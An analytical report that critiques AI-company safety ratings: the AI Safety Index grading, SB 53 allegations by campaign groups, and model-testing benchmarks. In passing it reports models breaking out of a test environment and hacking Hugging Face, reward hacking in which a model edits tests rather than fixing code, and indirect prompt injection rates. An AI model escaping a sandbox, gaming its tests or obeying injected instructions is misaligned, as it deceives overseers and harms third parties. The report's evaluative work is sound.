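| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
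| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. (The report's key findings put the ceiling for this domain at C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.)

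The panel also criticised the top four companies for retreating from their promises to pause. It found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that the frameworks rarely state thresholds in numbers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy.

Some companies received lower grades because of real-world harms than their benchmark results alone would have earned. xAI failed on current harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. The reviewers also cited lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides. The institute concedes that the current harms domain probably understates the harm, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss much of it. Its report leaves out how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. SaferAI, by contrast, gives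 companies credit for describing that security.

### How a total becomes a letter

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. All nine totals are consistent with rounding down, where a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached. So are the eight totals in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The last column below shows the letters that rounding to the nearest value would give.

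| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer letter, rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D- |
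| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | | F |

Both rules are reasonable, but they give different grades to six of the nine companies. With rounding to the nearest value, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. The institute then could not have supported one of its key findings, that inadequate safety is a global problem because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed.

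OpenAI's letter grade fell after its score dropped by 0.03, while Google DeepMind kept its C after a drop more than twice as large. The grade boundary seems to have caused an inconsistency in the report, which gives OpenAI "C+, 2.28" in the text of the results section and a C in the table beneath it.

A small change in one reviewer's grades could move these letters back. Suppose all seven reviewers graded every domain, and one of them had marked every company 0.3 higher, the step from a C to a C+. Every total would rise by 0.3/7, or about 0.043. Anthropic would reach 2.70 and get a B-, and OpenAI would reach 2.32 and get its C+ back. Not every reviewer actually graded every domain, so a single reviewer has more influence in the domains with fewer graders.

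The order of the top companies is much more robust than the letter grades. Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is always higher than Meta's. Almost any weighting of the domains would therefore leave these four companies in the same order. SaferAI's ordering of Anthropic and OpenAI was much less stable.

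Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the current harms domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C- and xAI has an F. Without that domain, all three would score roughly 0.7, and the published letter grades are too coarse to show which company would be ahead.

### What the individual grades would show

Z.ai received an F in three domains, but not every reviewer can have given it an F in all three. Its total is 0.88, so its six domain averages add up to about 5.28. A C- average must be below 2.0, a D- below 1.0 and a D below 1.3, so its three passing domains add up to less than 4.3. This assumes that the institute rounds domain averages down as well. If it rounded them to the nearest letter, the totals of Meta and Z.ai would be higher than their domain grades allow. The three F averages must therefore add up to at least 0.98, and they would add up to zero if every reviewer had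 given an F.

With seven reviewers, 0.98 is equivalent to about ten D- grades out of 21, so the panel may have split almost evenly between F and D-. But the total would be the same if one reviewer gave Z.ai a C+ in all three domains and the other six gave it an F in each, and readers would want to know about such a serious outlier. The institute reports no measure of how far its reviewers disagree, so even this rough bound has to be inferred from the total.

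The reviewers' comments show that they sometimes treated missing evidence differently. The institute had little evidence about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F on governance. Their conduct may have worsened, or more reviewers may have started to count missing evidence against them.

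Reviewers face a similar choice with Chinese law. Under incident reporting, the sheets have the same text for all three Chinese companies, describing what the law requires of them but not what each has done. The institute lets each reviewer decide how much credit a company deserves for being subject to a law, and two careful reviewers could easily differ by a whole letter grade.

Changes in the panel are another problem. Two of the eight reviewers from Winter 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the Summer 2026 panel, and Robert Trager joined it. If the six who stayed again gave OpenAI an average of 2.31, and everyone graded every domain, a newcomer who gave it 2.10, less than one step lower, would bring the average down to 2.28, so OpenAI could have lost its C+ without doing anything differently.

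The biggest falls are harder to explain by the change in reviewers. If that change alone had lowered DeepSeek's score from 1.02 to 0.47, the two departing reviewers would have had to give it about 2.4 on average while the other six gave it about 0.55, which is very unlikely. The institute could settle the question for every company by publishing the change in the average among the six reviewers who served on both panels.

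### Reasons to keep the grades confidential

The institute gives no reason for the confidentiality in its account of its method, but several are plausible. A professor may have students who hope to work at OpenAI, or may need Google DeepMind's cooperation for research. Another may live in a country whose government cares how its companies do. These reviewers might grade more frankly if nobody can trace a failing grade to them. Companies would also have less to gain from lobbying the reviewer who graded them lowest, and reviewers might be less tempted to grade with their own reputations in mind. Since the reviewers are unpaid, some might refuse to take part if their grades were public.

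Some reviewers do not seem to need the protection of confidential grades. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute quotes David Krueger, one of the reviewers, calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Russell also criticises the industry there under his own name. But the case for confidentiality rests on other reviewers, who may have more to lose.

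The case for confidentiality justifies withholding who gave which grade, but not everything else. The institute could publish the number of reviewers for each domain and the gap between the highest and lowest grades without revealing who gave Mistral an F. Publishing all the grades with the names removed would be riskier, because several reviewers have well-known opinions and a reader might guess who gave which set of grades.

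### The institute grades its own cause

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute itself. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The institute organised that statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The indicator's definition does not mention this and describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition. Five pages later, in an entry on Z.ai, the report calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

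There is a decent argument for the survey indicator, since the domain is about sharing information and the survey covers matters that companies rarely publish. But not answering counts twice, because the company loses credit on this indicator and reviewers have less evidence in the other domains.

The indicator about the statement is much harder to defend. A company could manage its risks very well and still oppose a prohibition, or it could sign and change nothing. The indicator also barely distinguishes between companies. The only chief executive to sign was Z.ai's, and the only other signatories recorded in the sheets are a handful of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

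If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, each would count for a sixtieth of the total score. Raising one indicator from an F to an A would then add about 0.07 to the total, and raising two would add about 0.13. Z.ai is in fifth place by 0.01. It answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

Other indicators in the domain reward companies that support safety regulation and whose leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk. These are reasonable things to want, but they measure a company's attitudes, and a reader may take the grade as a measure of how it handles danger. Leaving out the information sharing domain would lower the totals of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 0.1 to 0.2, but wouldn't change the order of the top four.

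The institute has taken sides on some of what it grades. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes it as an organisation that "campaigns against the dangers of AI". In 2023 the institute published an open letter, signed by Russell, asking all AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. An organisation can campaign and still grade fairly, and the institute leaves the scoring to a panel, but it picks that panel, chooses the indicators, collects the evidence and writes up the findings.

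The evidence given to the reviewers already includes some interpretation. In the sheet on extreme risks, for instance, the institute's staff describe a "dissonance" between Anthropic's public warnings and its weaker commitments. That description may be fair, but a reviewer who reads it before grading is no longer judging from the evidence alone. If all seven reviewers agree, their agreement may partly reflect the view of the person who wrote the sheet.

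Reviewers who set their own weights can also treat companies unevenly. The institute added an indicator on military use in this edition, and its report describes military work or policy reversals at six of the nine companies. xAI has committed to deploying its systems for the military "without ideological constraints". But the institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

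The institute also has a tie to companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, sits on its board (Future of Life Institute, *Our people*). He led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million (EA Forum, *Anthropic*), and was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). He was also one of SaferAI's main funders in 2024, so both raters that put Anthropic first have a link to him.

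This doesn't mean that Tallinn influenced any grade. The index criticizes Anthropic, and in Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* he said he was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded didn't sign the 2023 letter. But the index's description of its method mentions conflicts of interest only for reviewers, whom the institute chose partly because they had none, although one more sentence could have covered the board.

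### Mistral and the open models

Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports Mistral's complaint that the index is a system for closed models and penalises open ones. Many of Mistral's models are "open-weight", which means anyone can download and modify them. Businesses that use these models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build the safety controls they need. Mistral added that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

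Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replied that it had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most companies, had chosen not to answer the survey. Five of the nine companies answered. He said he had expected more from Mistral, given Europe's lead in AI safety. His reply helps explain why the reviewers had so little evidence on Mistral, but he didn't address whether the criteria suit open models.

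The objection is partly valid for current harms, because a benchmark may test the model as Mistral released it, while the public uses it with a customer's filters added. The domain also includes an indicator on preventing users from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once people have the weights. But this difficulty is a real danger and not just an artefact of the criteria, because someone who downloads a Mistral model for help with a weapon won't add the controls that a bank may well add.

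The objection is weaker elsewhere. Mistral still hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and an open-weight developer can write a framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other developer. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is more important for open models, because a company can't recall a model once others have copied it. Boursorama also notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish many open-weight models, and all three rank above Mistral.

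Still, those four companies all finished in the bottom five. That could be because the criteria are biased against open models or because these companies manage risk less well, and the ranking alone doesn't show which. The index has no grades for single indicators, so outsiders can't test this by removing the indicators that might be unfair to open models and grading everyone again. They can, however, change a company's grade for a whole domain. If Mistral had Alibaba Cloud's C- for current harms, its total would be between 0.50 and 0.66. It would pass DeepSeek and perhaps xAI, but it would still have an F.

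### Does the index change what companies do?

In its summary of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute writes that it aims to counter commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This can work only if companies care enough about their grades to change something, and the change reduces risk.

Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved because of the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the panel credited it with a more detailed framework and better analysis of threats. But Meta might have made the same changes without being graded. New people took over its AI work in 2025, and the institute links Meta's greater interest in catastrophic risk to that change. Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were also approaching, and the institute mentions them when it describes how five companies updated their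 frameworks.

Of the eight companies in both editions, seven got a lower total in the summer, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The four best-rated companies all weakened their pause promises while the index covered them. These declines don't show that the index does harm, because competition between the companies is a more plausible cause. Meta's total rose, but that doesn't prove that the index works, since the rise may also have another cause.

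The grades can also change without any change in how a company handles risk. xAI's total fell by 0.52 in the first edition since 2024 for which it didn't answer the survey. Some of that fall surely reflects Grok's conduct, but some may reflect missing information. A company can also raise its grade with documents alone. On its web page, the institute suggests how each company could improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", and it advises several of them to publish a framework.

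Better evidence would be a specific change recommended in the index that a company made without pressure from laws or competitors, ideally with staff or internal records confirming the reason. Researchers could also compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, though the comparison would not be very precise because there are so few frontier developers. Mistral is an interesting case to follow because it has been rated for the first time.

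The index's clearest effect so far is on disclosure. Five companies answered the institute's questions, and some of the answers were new to outsiders. Google DeepMind and Meta supplied details of their whistleblowing arrangements. OpenAI revealed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

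OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, and the panel sensibly recommended that it assess those risks before broad internal use. The sheets also list Anthropic and Meta as having fully implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are listed as still in progress. Anthropic's listing relies on the company's own word. The institute can't verify such claims, so a company reading the index may conclude that a confident answer will hurt its rating less than a frank one.

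## Campaigning groups: allegations, report cards and consumer ratings

The Future of Life Institute can mark a company down for a vague survey answer, but it has no power to fine a company that answers falsely. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek a fine from a large AI developer that publishes no safety framework or breaks the one it has. SaferAI and the institute had to write their own criteria, but campaigning groups can now judge a company against a legal rule instead, and some have done so.

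Tyler Johnston founded one of these groups, The Midas Project, in 2024. His *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024) says the group uses "public advocacy" to push AI companies to govern themselves better. Its first campaign targeted Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents. In June 2025, Midas and the Tech Oversight Project released "The OpenAI Files", a report on what they considered OpenAI's broken promises and conflicts of interest. Midas had taken a clear position on OpenAI well before it first accused the company of breaking SB 53.

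### What SB 53 requires, and what it leaves visible

*California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four main duties for developers. The public can see much more of a developer's compliance with some of these duties than with others.

| Duty | Who receives the result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The public | Whether it exists and what it promises |
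| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | The public | Whether it appeared in time and covers what it should |
| Send in assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, since the summaries are confidential |
| Report critical safety incidents | The same office | Only anonymised totals, from 2027 |

Every frontier developer's transparency report must include basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, and the part outsiders played. "Large" here means yearly revenue above $500 million.

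A company that breaks its own framework faces an unusual kind of penalty, because the state is enforcing a standard the company wrote. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### The allegation about Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI, the company formerly known as xAI, released its Grok 4.5 model on July 8, 2026. Midas soon alleged that the release broke SB 53. The allegation has three parts:

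- **Rule:** a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.
- **Evidence:** SpaceXAI published no such report when it released Grok 4.5.
- **Conclusion:** SpaceXAI broke the law.

The evidence was easy to check that week. In *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, the weekly AI newsletter Transformer reported that SpaceXAI had published some benchmark results but no safety information. The day after Grok 4.5's release, handyai noted in *Model Drop* that it had no model card, although the company had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1.

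The allegation is harder to check now because SpaceXAI has since published a card, whose stated "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. A later card can't make the release compliant, because the rule sets a deadline as well as a content requirement, but someone who finds the card today may think Midas was wrong. The relevant evidence is a dated record of the company's website on July 8, and anyone who makes this kind of allegation should save one.

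Another condition is that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders can't check this directly for Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI hasn't even published the model's number of parameters. It would be surprising if the model fell below the threshold, since Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling it "an Opus-class model", a comparison with one of Anthropic's more powerful lines of models. Still, this step of the allegation is an inference, and SpaceXAI could refute it by publishing a training compute figure that doesn't exceed the threshold.

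SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have answered Midas publicly, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't seem to have announced any action over the release. We can't infer much from either, because a company facing a possible fine has good reason to keep quiet whether or not it did anything wrong, and investigations can take months and usually aren't public.

Midas claimed only that one document was missing on one date. Readers can check this by looking for the document, even if they disagree with everything else Midas believes. The claim didn't require a scoring method because Midas didn't have to weigh a missing report against, say, a weak whistleblowing policy.

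The allegation covers very little, however. It doesn't show that SpaceXAI's models are more dangerous than anyone else's. It also doesn't show that the developers Midas hasn't accused are complying, because an outsider can't tell which of them Midas investigated and cleared and which it never looked at. A rater that scores twelve companies on the same criteria has at least looked at all of them.

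### When the company writes the rule

Midas's allegations against OpenAI concern promises in OpenAI's own documents, and they depend more on interpretation. Fortune (2026) reported the first in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cyber risk. Midas said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

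OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. It also cited "proxy evaluations" and the judgment of its experts to say that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. Midas objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

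This allegation has two disputed steps. Readers can partly settle the first by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read it and found nothing ambiguous. The second depends on what OpenAI's experts concluded in private, which outsiders can't check. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

It isn't obvious whether an ambiguous promise should be read in the company's favor. If a company can decide what its framework means on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework means very little. But if the state punishes companies under the strictest reading of every promise, they'll make fewer promises. SB 53 therefore makes the firm wording that SaferAI rewards legally riskier, and a developer that wants to avoid fines can change "will" to "may".

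Midas's next claim against OpenAI, described in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), was stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to assess each new model on four kinds of risk and place it in one of three tiers for each: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards (OpenAI's name for its model cards) for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no tiers.

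OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those assessments can't replace the missing tier.

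OpenAI's reply leaves it in a difficult position. If it didn't place the three models in a tier for loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did, the result probably belonged in the transparency report, which SB 53 requires to cover the results of catastrophic risk assessments done under the framework. OpenAI may have written some of the tiers for European law and not for California's, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on "systemic risk", the European Union's term. That defence might work for manipulation, but it would be much less convincing for loss of control, which is hard to describe as anything other than a catastrophic risk.

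Readers can check nearly all of this by searching three public system cards for the word "tier". They are far better placed than they were after the February dispute because OpenAI wrote a more specific promise.

### California's lawsuit is about something else

California eventually sued OpenAI, but apparently not over what Midas alleged. Bonta served a subpoena on the company on October 1, 2026, as part of an investigation into the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions that the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of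 creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost far more than a $1 million fine. That may be part of why he chose other laws. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

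The lawsuit is another allegation, about other conduct, and no court has ruled on it, so it doesn't confirm Midas's claims. It does show how much of the risk Midas can't see. The Hugging Face attack began during a test inside OpenAI, and SB 53 keeps assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. An attorney general can subpoena internal records, but Midas has to work from what OpenAI publishes.

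### The OpenAI Report Card

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California Attorney General Rob Bonta that allowed it to restructure. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company. A year later, a website called the *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI on its duties under the memorandum and the law.

The introduction uses "we" without naming the issuer, which is most likely EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring. The report card mentions a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, and an Economic Security Project press release describes a letter from EyesOnOpenAI to him on the same subject. In that release Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, called on him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". If EyesOnOpenAI is the issuer, it had publicly demanded changes to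 the agreement months before it graded OpenAI on it. Readers shouldn't have to infer this from a reference to a letter.

The grade for nonprofit control shows how the report card works:

| | |
|---|---|
| Facts | The foundation has 11 directors. On September 9, 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who became the second director without a seat on the company's board. |
| Requirement | Under the memorandum, the foundation had to add one such director within a year. |
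| Judgement | "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent" |

The facts are easy to check because the issuer links to OpenAI's announcements, news reports and the memorandum. The first half of the judgement follows from these facts, since the memorandum required one more director and OpenAI appointed one in time.

The second half also depends on how much overlap the agreement was meant to allow. The issuer argues that nine directors who serve on both boards can't put the charitable mission first while they also have obligations to investors. This is a serious argument, because the nine would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. But shared directors know what the company is doing, and a fully separate nonprofit board might learn about a dangerous model too late. Bonta also signed an agreement that called for one new director, not five.

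The issuer could have linked the facts to the judgement with a rule, such as "most of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board". OpenAI would then need six independent directors, and anyone could see that it failed with two. Without such a rule, nobody can say whether four would have been enough. OpenAI can't tell what would earn it a better grade, and a second reviewer couldn't reproduce the grade it got.

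Some of the wording also overstates the facts. The issuer writes that OpenAI made the appointment "at the last minute" and about six weeks before the deadline. If the deadline was October 27, a year after the date on the memorandum, the gap was 48 days, or nearly seven weeks. The issuer adds that the timing looks like a public relations move, which is a guess about motive. The same entry lists OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its executives and directors hold stakes, including stakes worth more than $2 billion held by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Those dealings may well deserve scrutiny, but the issuer doesn't explain how they affect a grade for nonprofit control.

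The grade for safety has a plainer problem, which is the timing of the events it cites. It reads "Removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since", and according to the summary beneath it, OpenAI has dissolved four teams since the restructuring. The longer explanation names the teams and spreads the closures over roughly two years. One of them, Superalignment, closed in 2024, before the memorandum existed, so that closure can't have broken an agreement OpenAI hadn't yet signed. OpenAI may still have a bad record on safety teams.

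The foundation is legally required to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee. As evidence that it hasn't, the issuer cites doubts that another coalition, Not For Private Gain, raised in November 2025. The agreement was then only a few weeks old, so those doubts aren't evidence of how OpenAI behaved during the following year. The issuer also cites the Hugging Face incident, but a well-staffed committee could have failed to prevent that too. To its credit, the issuer claims only that the record "suggests" the committee may lack resources. Direct evidence would be the committee's staff numbers, its budget and how often it met.

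Not For Private Gain (2026) also distrusts OpenAI, but its review of the restructuring that September was more careful on a similar point. It wrote that the foundation may lack the staff and access it needs to oversee the company, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public. It also told readers which information would settle the question, and set out what OpenAI should include in the first annual report it owes under the agreements.

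### Ratings of chatbots for children

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit best known for its age ratings of films and apps, also publishes risk ratings of AI products for children. Unlike someone checking a claim about SB 53, parents can't look up whether a chatbot is safe for a thirteen-year-old. Nobody has written it down, so somebody has to talk to the chatbot and see what it does.

That means the rater needs to publish how many messages it sent as well as the transcripts. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, launches a chatbot for teenagers. A consumer group opens an account as a thirteen-year-old, sends 40 messages about dieting and gets two dangerous replies. A transcript would show that the chatbot gave those replies, but parents would also want to know how often it does this. Two in 40 is alarming, but the same transcripts could reflect a much lower rate if the group had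 sent 4,000 messages and published the worst two replies.

Larkfield might then send the same 40 messages, get no dangerous replies and announce that the rating was wrong. If each message independently has a 5% chance of a dangerous reply, 40 messages will produce none about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40), so this result would be rather weak evidence that the group made a mistake. The company might also have changed the chatbot in the meantime. To check the reported incidents, an outsider needs the messages, the number of attempts, the age given for the account, its settings and the date. A published rule for turning the replies into a risk level would let them check the rating too.

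Common Sense Media has its own interests in this area. An analysis for the California Assembly lists it among the supporters of SB 53. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, whose chatbot children use, to produce AI guidance for families and teachers. In January 2026 the two joined forces on a California ballot measure about children's safety with AI. These ties could make Common Sense Media gentler on OpenAI, or harsher if it wanted to prove its independence, and parents can't tell which from the rating alone. The partnership matters much less if Common Sense Media rates OpenAI's products and their competitors' with the same messages and publishes all the replies.

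### How much a cause should count against a finding

A campaigner's cause doesn't determine whether an accusation is true. Midas's opinion of AI companies, for example, has no bearing on whether SpaceXAI published a transparency report on July 8. But the cause does affect how much a reader can learn from an accusation made without evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers for illustration, that there is a 30% chance a company has broken a promise. A neutral reviewer would accuse it in 80% of cases where it had and 10% of cases where it hadn't. A campaigner accuses more readily, in 95% and 50% of those cases. After an accusation from the neutral reviewer, the chance that the company broke its promise is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. After the same accusation from the campaigner, it is 0.285/(0.285 + 0.35), or about 45%. The campaigner catches more real breaches, but its accusation alone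 is weaker evidence. If either of them links to a document that proves the breach, the reader can rely on the document instead of these percentages.

Support from other groups adds little to an allegation if they share the accuser's cause. Encode's lawyer backed Midas on GPT-5.3-Codex, but Encode, then called Encode Justice, had sponsored SB 53. So had Economic Security California Action, the sister organisation of a member of EyesOnOpenAI. These groups naturally want the law enforced. The bill's opponents, such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, have the opposite interest, and OpenAI's statement that it is "confident" in its compliance deserves no more trust than Midas's statement that OpenAI isn't complying.

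The Midas Project has one safeguard, in that it says it takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and none from their leaders. That should stop a developer from paying for silence or for an attack on a rival, although "direct" leaves room for money given through a foundation. It doesn't address bias from the group's own convictions, which is more likely in a campaigning group. Midas could address that by publishing a list of every release it checked against SB 53, including those where it found nothing wrong.

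## Ratings based on tests of models: the Frontier Hazard Tracker and Chatbot Arena

A rater that tests models should likewise publish a list of every run, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. Readers need the full list to check a model's score, which is usually its failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Raters who test models rely little on companies' own claims, but readers have to trust the rater's account of the tests unless enough of the record is public.

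### From a run to a rank

Reward hacking is one of the behaviours these raters measure. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for a training problem in which a model learns an unintended solution that still earns a high reward. For example, a coding model told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. A model that learns to do this in training may keep doing it after release.

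To measure how often models cheat, a rater writes tasks that contain a loophole and gives each task to each model several times, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. The rater then uses a scoring rule to decide which runs count as failures, and ranks the models by failure rate. Suppose Larkfield's and Tern's models each get 25 tasks five times. If Larkfield's cheats in 10 of its 125 runs and Tern's in 15, their failure rates are 8% and 12%, so Larkfield ranks first.

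Larkfield can't improve this score by rewriting its safety framework. The rater can also test models from companies that publish almost nothing, whereas SaferAI had to leave out the six developers that never wrote a framework. A second team can try to replicate the rates using the same tasks, settings and scoring rule.

The scoring rule still involves judgement. Someone has to decide whether it counts as cheating if the model edits the tests and tells the user. Raters often hand such decisions to other AI models to avoid reading thousands of transcripts, and these judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheats will score about 1%. When the rates are this low, the rater should publish the judge's error rate and have people read every flagged run, which is feasible because there are so few.

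A scoring rule that counts only harmful answers can also favour useless models, because a model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of how well safeguards hold up against malicious requests, therefore pairs each malicious prompt with a harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals.

Tests of models don't cover most of what SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute look at. They can't show that Larkfield's chief executive can overrule the head of safety, or how well the company guards its model weights. Outside raters can normally test only models that are available to customers, so they would have missed the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

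A failure rate also depends heavily on the tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. A newer OpenAI model has a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's tasks. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem, or Gray Swan's tasks may prompt less cheating. Nobody can tell which without running both models on both sets of tasks.

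### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker found

Gray Swan, a security company that Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded in 2023, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker launched with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, human-AI interaction and bias among the areas the benchmarks cover. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also mentions dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) and excessive output.

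Most of the press coverage concerns two benchmarks. One measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and the other measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | |
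| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | | 94.3% |

These two reports don't give the figures missing from the table. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking. Google DeepMind has the best two models on one benchmark and the worst on the other, but they are different models. The table therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon cheats or whether Gemini 3.8 Flash is easy to hijack.

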